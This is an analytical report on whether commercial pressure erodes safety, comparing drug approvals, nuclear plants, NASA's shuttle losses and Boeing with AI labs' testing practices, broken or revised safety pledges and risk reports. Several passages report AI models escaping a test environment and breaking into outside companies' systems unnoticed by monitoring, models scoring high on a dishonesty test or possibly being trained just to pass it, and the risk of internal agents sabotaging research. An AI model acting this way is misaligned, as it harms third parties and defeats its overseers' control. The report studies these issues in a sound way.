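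One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so the riskier ones would tend to reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and his co-authors respond that they got similar results when they compared these drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear data errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had already disputed the 2008 study.

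The deadlines clearly affected the FDA's decisions and probably made some of them worse, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Even if the harm is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug.

### Where profit and safety went together

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is the best-known evidence against the idea that the profit motive harms safety. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that had not changed hands, using measures such as fires and workers' radiation exposure. She found no decline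 in safety, and some measures improved. The reactors also produced more electricity after they were sold.

A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, but the new owner bore the loss itself and so had a financial reason to prevent faults. Federal inspectors also work permanently at every American plant. But Hausman could measure only small failures, and a drop in those does not prove that a meltdown has become less likely.

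Investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage, particularly where governance is weak. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, since analysts may make managers more careful for most of the year but more tempted to cut corners when earnings are close to the forecast. UCLA Anderson Review also describes research in which injuries fell in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. The new owners had no quarterly forecasts to meet, and they wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

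Lenders, by contrast, seem to make work less safe when they gain influence over a firm that has broken the terms of its loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the cost-cutting that follows to more injuries and illness among ordinary employees. So an owner's desire for profit matters less than whether unsafe work will cost that owner money soon enough for them to notice.

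### How NASA got used to damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to find out what people under pressure were thinking, which statistics can't show. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

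The engineers who designed the joint had not expected hot gas to damage the rings at all, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring had a large safety margin and a second ring behind it, and went on flying. When later flights brought back worse damage, they ran more tests and again found reasons to call the risk acceptable, treating each safe landing as evidence that the next launch would be safe too.

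Vaughan coined the term normalisation of deviance for this gradual shift in what people accept. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule. At NASA, engineers reported the damage, managers reviewed it, and both signed the documents that procedure required, but over time they came to consider more damage acceptable.

On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far, and those rings had some of the worst damage. NASA's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer without NASA on the line, then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

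The engineers were right, but they argued their case badly. The presidential commission on the accident later pointed out that heat damage had occurred on all four flights with rings colder than 66°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Nobody presented that comparison during the call. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he felt he had to prove the launch was unsafe, when NASA normally expected its contractors to prove that a launch was safe.

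Vaughan argues that the managers who approved the Challenger launch could do so in good faith because years of pressure to fly had already shaped what everyone regarded as an acceptable risk. In her account, they did not knowingly risk seven lives to keep to the schedule. Others put more weight on the pressure on the evening of the decision. If Vaughan is right, looking for an executive who knowingly chose the schedule over safety will miss many of the cases that matter.

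### How a fixed date reached the Columbia engineers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found much the same habits at NASA seventeen years later, and found that a launch deadline had made them harder to break. The International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House had in effect put NASA on probation. To win back trust, NASA's leaders promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the station, by 19 February 2004. NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to that date.

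Pieces of insulating foam had been falling off the space shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights, although the design rules did not allow it. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters on the shuttle Atlantis. If managers had formally classified the strike as an anomaly, NASA would have had to resolve it before flying again. Instead, they ordered a study and let its due date slip until after the next two launches.

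Columbia was the second of those launches. About 82 seconds into its flight, on 16 January 2003, foam struck the left wing. Engineers tried to get the military to photograph the damage in orbit, but the managers running the mission saw no need and the request lapsed. The manager who chaired the mission team was also preparing for the next flight, and she worried about whether the reasoning that had kept the shuttle flying after October was sound, because delaying the next flight could also delay Node 2. Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

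The Node 2 date made it harder for NASA staff to call the foam a danger to the crew, because anyone who did would also have been calling for a halt to the flights. No one ordered them to ignore the foam for the sake of Node 2. When the board asked about schedule pressure, senior managers tended to play it down, while people lower in the organisation said they felt it.

An inquiry like this one has the opposite problem to the Berkeley group's. Investigators look closely at the flight that ended in disaster and rarely at those that landed safely under an equally tight schedule, so they can show how the pressure could have led to the accident, but not how often similar pressure does no harm.

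### What Boeing's managers and engineers saw

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required such training. Its engineers added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

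American regulators delegate much of the checking of a new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the regulator's behalf while the company pays them. The industry calls interference with that work "undue pressure". In 2016, two years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing surveyed these employees, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) later published the results. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how often a manager actually changed a technical decision.

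After the crashes, Congress ordered a review by a panel of experts. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024 that it had found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Some employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. Boeing said it had taken steps to encourage staff to speak up but had more to do.

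The same gap between senior leaders and everyone else appeared at NASA, and it can arise without anyone lying. Executives hear about problems after several layers of managers have summarised them, and they seldom know when someone has decided not to mention one. An AI lab's chief executive could sincerely report that nobody feels rushed, but the people who test the models would be a more reliable source.

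### Counting harm at an AI lab

The injury studies can detect differences between groups because injuries are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference between two equally large groups of workers, a researcher would need roughly 1,150 injuries in the safer group, even if injuries were independent of one another. Researchers will hopefully never have that many AI-assisted biological attacks to study.

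Prevented harm is even harder to count at a lab than at a factory. If testers delay a model by two weeks and fix a dangerous flaw, no one can show what would have happened otherwise. Cohn and Wardlaw gave this difficulty as a reason why factories cut safety spending, so the temptation to cut is probably at least as strong at a lab. We can't estimate how strong from the percentages for factories or drug reviews.

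Who gets hurt also matters, because a factory's injured workers cost their employer money, whereas a dangerous AI model would mostly harm strangers. Pollution is a closer comparison. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2022 study by Jacob Thomas and colleagues, in which American firms released 15% more toxic material when they met or just beat their earnings forecasts than when the result was not close. But a model that visibly misbehaves drives away customers within days, much as a shutdown hurts a reactor's owner. Labs under pressure would probably keep fixing faults that customers notice and cut back on testing for rare disasters.

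Outsiders can still look for signs of haste. The evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they harmed patients, because approval dates are easy to count. The equivalent dates at an AI lab are when testers received the final version of a model, when they finished testing it, and when it went on sale. If testing takes six weeks when no launch is near and ten days when one is, the launch date probably cut the testing short, whether or not anyone is harmed.

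## Do labs do what they promised when a model ships?

Two large audits have compared AI companies' safety promises with what they later did or published. One scored sixteen companies on the commitments they made to the White House, and the other graded nine on their safety practices up to June 2026. Neither followed a model through the last weeks before launch, when a promise is most likely to interfere with the release, so we also need to look at individual releases.

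### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored every company that had signed. Eight more companies had joined the first seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. All sixteen had made the same eight commitments:

- to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming
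- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it without the lab's safeguards
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated images and sound
- to report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are
- to research the risks AI poses to society
- to use AI on society's greatest problems

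The White House didn't specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to red-team its models. Two of them separately answered every question for each company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers counted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

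The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with four. The order at the top means little, since OpenAI led Anthropic by only one point and the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen at zero. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero if it published nothing about how it did so. Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness about security could weaken it, and that the commitment hardly suits companies that mostly don't develop models. They add that each available point had gone to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

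Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or sound models got full marks. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

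One of the 30 questions comes close to asking who decides. To get the point, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, had published enough to earn it, but none of the others had, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof that they were keeping their commitments. A high score therefore shows that a company disclosed a lot. It is weaker evidence of what the company did, and no evidence of what it would do if keeping a commitment might delay a launch.

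### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute tried to judge conduct as well as disclosure in the Summer 2026 edition of its index. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and the harm companies' products already do. They used system cards, press investigations, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew well, and decided individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

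No company in the index scored higher than a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 (which the index lists as a C in one place and a C+ in another), Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a middling grade reflects agreement or a mix of high and low grades. The institute also campaigns on AI, and its views affect the scoring. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could lose marks for not signing even if it had kept all its own promises.

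The panel criticised the leading labs for retreating from their pause pledges. For risk assessment, which covers testing before release, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, and the other five labs a D- or F. The institute found no sign that any of the nine had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations.

The evidence behind the institute's grades is more useful than the grades for judging what happens at a launch. The institute cites the leading labs' system cards by page and prints the companies' survey answers, so readers who distrust its opinions can use the evidence themselves. It admits that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

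### Promises and practice at individual releases

Journalists and campaigners have compared what labs promised with what they did at particular launches. Several of the cases below come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Fortune (2025) reported on a missing model card (Google's term for a system card), and the campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of the case. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised a Financial Times investigation of testing at OpenAI.

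| When | Lab and release | Promise | What happened | Company's explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | xAI, safety framework | Publish a framework, as agreed at Seoul, by a date xAI set itself | xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February and a fuller version six months late | Gallagher gives none | Gallagher |
| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Report publicly on a new model's abilities and safety | Google released the model without a model card and published one almost a month later | The charge is "inaccurate"; a fuller report would come with the final version | Fortune, PauseAI |
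| April 2025 | OpenAI, new models | Test models before release, with no minimum time | Testers reportedly had days, compared with six months for GPT-4 | OpenAI pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework | Semafor, City AM |
| August 2025 | xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Never deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a set test | xAI released a model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model meant for coding | Gallagher |
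| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Add safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) once a model rates High in cybersecurity | OpenAI released the model and conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous and applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods | Gallagher |
| February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Evaluate again after a "material increase in performance" | Google released the update without publishing new evaluations | Tests of the older model applied; Google later said it had run extra ones | Gallagher |

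Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest breach in the table, because xAI had chosen both the test and the limit. It released the model a week after publishing the rule, so it had little time to learn that the rule was a bad one. Its explanation is also weak, because a coding model often acts on a user's computer with little supervision, and Gallagher argues that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous there. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, one point under the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest or trained it just enough to pass.

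The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than the existing frontier, and Google advertised this one as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could not easily argue that the model was too minor to count. Google instead distinguished the version it had released in March from a final version still to come. If a lab can postpone its safety report by calling a release unfinished, the public may use the model for weeks before they can read about its risks.

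When the card did appear, it was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety testing "meager", Fortune reported. According to PauseAI, Google updated it on 28 April to mention outside testers but didn't name them. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

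Google did give the British institute the model, but only after releasing it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. So the statement was accurate, but the institute's findings cannot have influenced the decision to launch. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and may well have finished its own tests before the launch. In that case it withheld information from the public but did not skip a safety check, which would be a less serious failing. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had when the model came out, and a model card is largely meant to let them check.

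OpenAI's shorter safety tests didn't break a promise, because it had committed to testing its models and even a five-day test meets that commitment. Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough as well as shorter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester, quoted by City AM, called the change "reckless". Some of the reduction could be harmless, because computers can now run many tests that people once ran by hand. But the sources also said that OpenAI was spending less on reducing the risks its testers found, which automation doesn't explain.

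The two cases from February 2026 depend on how a rule is read. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. It argued that the extra safeguards were required only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and acknowledged that it had no robust test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the same passage and found it unambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading was reasonable, it let the company proceed without a robust test for the ability to work alone, and the company could as easily have treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

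Google's update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers from circumstantial evidence that the updated Deep Think was already running on 3.1 Pro. If she is right, Google could have published the proper evaluations with Deep Think by delaying the update a week.

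The table can't show how often labs break their promises, because watchdogs look for violations and models released with their safety reports don't make the news. These accounts also don't include what was said inside the companies, so the influence of the launch date is inferred from timing. But the table also leaves out less visible failures. Mistral and Z.ai both agreed at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that neither had.

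Safety reports from the leading labs have become much more detailed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its spring 2026 model, is more than a hundred pages long. California law now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, so publishing a report on time is weaker evidence of a lab's own priorities than it used to be.

### How long outside testers had in 2026

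The Future of Life Institute asked each company for the longest continuous access any outside tester had to its latest model before release. OpenAI, for GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both chose "more than two weeks", an option that covered up to three weeks. The institute's index gives no period for Anthropic or Meta.

Three weeks is longer than the few days the Financial Times reported, but it doesn't prove testing at OpenAI has recovered. The survey covered only the outside tester with the longest access, so others may still have had only days. Three weeks is also only about a ninth of the six months that testers reportedly had for GPT-4, a far less capable model.

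Some useful tests take longer than three weeks. In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do at a task that someone making a weapon would need to master. Such trials come closer to measuring the danger than any quiz does, but researchers have to recruit people and sometimes have them work in a laboratory. None of the nine companies reported a trial with the flagship model that the index examined. Anthropic had run trials with Claude Opus 4.6 but not with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's system cards have not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5.

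A lab may have good reasons to skip a trial. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already tested, and repeating a slow experiment for every small improvement would be wasteful. But when releases come close together, a lab that compares each model with the last, as the space shuttle's engineers did with each flight, can see only small improvements and never repeat the test.

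### What the testers could not see

When a model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, testers may miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out. OpenAI and Meta therefore gave at least some outside testers a version without that training. OpenAI also let testers who needed it read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Google DeepMind went less far, switching off the filters relevant to each tester's field.

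None of these three labs reported letting outsiders retrain the model or examine its internal workings, although the survey listed both as possible answers. Without retraining a model, testers can't find out directly what a thief could do with stolen weights. All three labs also limited how many questions testers could ask the model. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute early versions of Opus 4.7 and let it read the model's reasoning while the institute checked for signs of misalignment.

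Testers may also examine a slightly different model from the one the lab releases. OpenAI says its testers had both early versions of GPT-5.5 and the final candidates. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations, and acknowledged that the model card didn't mention them. Minor changes probably do little harm, but Google's statement is the only evidence that these were minor.

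The public sees less than outside testers do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over what their own reports include about the testers' findings. OpenAI's testers work under confidentiality agreements, so they also need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. METR published an account of one such assessment and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

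### Deciding what the results mean

Testing a model as promised achieves little if the test can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Labs measure hacking skill partly with exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.7 that the latest models had mastered nearly all such exercises. GPT-5.5 mastered OpenAI's professional-level set. Once every new model gets close to full marks, the lab has to look for harder tests or rely on judgement.

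Anthropic relies on judgement to decide whether a model could automate AI research, one of the abilities that its policy treats as dangerous. For Opus 4.7, the company's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, talked to staff, watched how they used the model, and concluded that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in its models' rate of improvement and found none that it could attribute to AI. It tested the model on standard research tasks too, but did not base the decision on the results.

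Pressure can influence a judgement like that. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. The policy could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown if a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he isn't neutral, since he helped design the policy.

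Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the stronger safeguards. But extra safeguards cost much less than a cancelled launch, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a doubt threatened the launch itself.

### Models that only the lab uses

Labs' staff use a new model before the public does, often for weeks or months. Many of the promises in this section don't apply during that time, because they take effect when a lab releases a model. The White House commitments dealt mainly with making products safe before release. The promise to protect model weights also covered unreleased models, but companies disclosed the least about that one.

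OpenAI kept its promise to test GPT-5.5 before release, but it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model was in broad use within the company. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use, and the institute's index records no answer from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

This matters because a model can do harm even when only its developer is using it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for that test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Those models were running without the monitoring and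 filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

Labs have a legitimate reason to switch safeguards off in a test, which is to learn what a model could do without them. But they then have to contain the model some other way, and in these cases they did not. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but didn't name one. He also suspected that the evaluations labs publish may not reflect how they use their models.

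The labs' own rules cover internal use to some extent. OpenAI's rules cover it for models at its Critical level, and Google DeepMind has added it to its framework. In a Future of Life Institute survey, one company said its formal rules for internal use are less strict than its rules for public release. OpenAI said in the same survey that a model rated High in cybersecurity could be a risk inside the company, for example by sabotaging research, and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. It had already begun to monitor its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own.

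Testing a model before staff may use it would probably delay a lab's work more than it first appears. Labs use their newest models to build the next ones, so a three-week wait for outside testers would also mean three weeks of slower research. Labs don't announce when their own engineers start using a model, so the public wouldn't notice either the delay or a skipped test.

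## Do pause pledges survive once they begin to bind?

A lab that publishes a safety report late faces embarrassment, but one that halts work on its best model could lose customers, investors and its lead over rivals. Pause pledges are therefore the safety commitments most likely to break under commercial pressure. Anthropic made the clearest one in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have their own rules about stopping, and how often those rules would apply depends on their wording.

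### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Semafor describes the 2023 pledge as a binary trigger: once a model crossed a set threshold, Anthropic had to halt its training unless the company was sure the model was safe. The policy itself required only measures that kept the risk acceptably low, which is a weaker standard than certainty, but it did specify what had to happen when a model crossed the threshold.

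Version 3.0, from February 2026, loosened that connection. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios. Its duty to wait can therefore end when a rival catches up, even if the model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and the clause doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead.

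This was the largest of several revisions that changed what Anthropic had to do.

| Revision | Before | After | How close the rule was to binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluate models every three months | Evaluate them every six months | Anthropic had missed the three-month limit by three days |
| May 2025 | Protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, among others | Leave sophisticated insiders out | Anthropic needed the standard for Claude Opus 4, which it released that month |
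| February 2026 | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen |
| By July 2026 | A short definition of when AI speeds up AI research dangerously | A more detailed definition | In August Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster |

The revisions have also become more frequent, with five of the policy's nine editions dating from 2026. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Two months later, Anthropic made its condition depend on its rivals.

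*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. The company had reported that the model substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which cover both theft of the model's weights and prompts that get round its refusals. The footnote that Anthropic amended that May belonged to the security half of these standards, so the company lowered the requirement in the same month that it had to meet it.

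Employees who know the defences are among the hardest thieves to stop, and Anthropic may have been right that this model did not yet justify the expense of guarding against them. But the change would have been more convincing a year earlier, before Anthropic knew how burdensome the requirement was.

Anthropic had more leeway when it dropped its pledge in February 2026. METR (2026), which reviewed the company's first risk report that May, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Automated research is only one of the dangers the policy covers, but nothing suggests that Anthropic dropped the pledge to sell a particular finished model.

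### What the other labs' rules require

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a pause pledge is the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. For a model that reaches it, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. At the High threshold, OpenAI may continue training with suitable security. The stricter rule had little practical effect until OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

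OpenAI was also changing its rules around this time, having begun to rewrite them after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. A lab that edits its framework just as the strictest part starts to apply deserves suspicion, but an accident is also a good reason to change a safety rule. The new monitoring, with its reported computing overhead of about 20%, suggests that OpenAI was tightening its requirements. It would be a bad sign if the finished version let OpenAI develop a Critical model with weaker safeguards than the old one required.

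Google DeepMind's framework also has conditions for halting both release and development, according to METR's comparison. The company came near one of its thresholds in the spring of 2025. Google wrote in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, quoted by Newman and colleagues, that the model's skill at cyberattacks had "passed our early warning alert threshold". The alert threshold is set below the critical capability level to give the company time to prepare. Google therefore did not have to halt anything, but it had notice that the next model or the one after might require it to.

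Meta has the most bluntly worded pledge: "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. As of December 2025, though, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model's ability to automate AI research would not have triggered the pledge. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

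How dangerous a model seems also depends on what the lab compares it with. OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind's threshold for such weapons measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. Under those definitions, neither lab can argue that its model is safe because a rival's is just as dangerous. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another company had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own was not unique, and it might never be required to stop. Meta's framework thus seems to have had an escape clause for competition before Anthropic added one, though Meta's was less conspicuous.

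### The case for giving up the pledge

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, a company that paused alone would barely delay a dangerous capability and would leave it to companies that might guard it less well. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

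Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has since urged an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 two of its senior staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might come to design and train their successors without people directing each step. Wanting a joint pause and refusing to pause alone is consistent, but it is also convenient, because a company that calls for a joint pause gives up nothing as long as its rivals refuse.

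A second argument for a softer rule builds on Karnofsky's complaint that the original policy pressured Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. A softer rule might produce more honest measurements, and the public might be safer with an honest report of a danger than with a strict rule that nobody admits triggering.

Anthropic also argues that the pledge's replacements do more good before a model reaches the threshold, when a pause pledge has little direct effect. Under version 3.0, the company publishes a roadmap of planned safety work, and risk reports in which it must argue that its current models, including some unreleased ones, are safe enough. Outsiders can challenge those arguments long before anything goes wrong. A member of the company's board contrasted this flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

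### The case against

The mast is a strange image for a defender of version 3.0 to choose. In Homer's story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to it because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them, and he orders the crew not to untie him however much he begs. The ropes are useful only because he can't remove them when he most wants to. Critics of the labs similarly argue that a pledge was never a constraint if the company revises it when keeping it would hurt the business.

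Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was only the most striking case, because it had talked the most about safety. He also rejects competition as an excuse, because he thinks the companies created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years. In his view, it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Nobody can test that claim, and Anthropic could not have passed a law by itself. But his argument shifts attention from whether one lab could realistically stop in 2026 to what the labs did earlier, when they had time to arrange for everyone to stop.

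The wording of the new clause supports the critics. It releases Anthropic from its promise to delay when rivals are close behind and waiting would lose it the lead. The promise therefore applies mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead to wait a few months and still be first, and so would lose relatively little by waiting. If Anthropic one day holds back a model under this rule, outsiders will learn less about its priorities than they would have from the same decision under the old rule.

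The pledge did constrain Anthropic to some extent. The company applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it narrowed one of them, and it had to build them in advance to avoid having to stop. Karnofsky's complaint also shows that people inside the company took the pledge seriously, since they wouldn't have felt pressure from a rule they expected to ignore. The pledge seems to have worked as a reason to prepare safeguards that the company could manage. Nobody can now know whether it would also have made Anthropic stop.

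### Do risk reports do more than a pledge?

The first test of the replacement came in May 2026, with METR's review of the February risk report. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

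METR also objected to the reasoning, because Anthropic had checked whether models could take over research entirely and had missed the possibility that they might greatly speed it up before then. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had come in since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests.

This episode can be read either way. Outside experts found real mistakes in a safety argument, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. Neither could have happened under a pledge that was still waiting for its trigger. But Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.6 for about three months based on an argument that its reviewers found inadequate. The review improved the written argument, and Anthropic had no obligation to withdraw the model while it made the corrections.

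The second risk report, which runs to 186 pages, came out on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a classifier that guards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap the company didn't notice for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of that risk upward. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left this out, so the reports do disclose some unwelcome facts.

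The roadmap has been easier to adjust. Anthropic logs changes to it, as it does for the policy. One goal was to explore isolated networks, which would cut the most sensitive computers off from the outside world. After initial discussions, the company became sceptical that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It still plans to finish the first phase of the work. In July 2026 it also dropped a 90-day limit for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. It promised instead that the public version would match the one most recently used in training.

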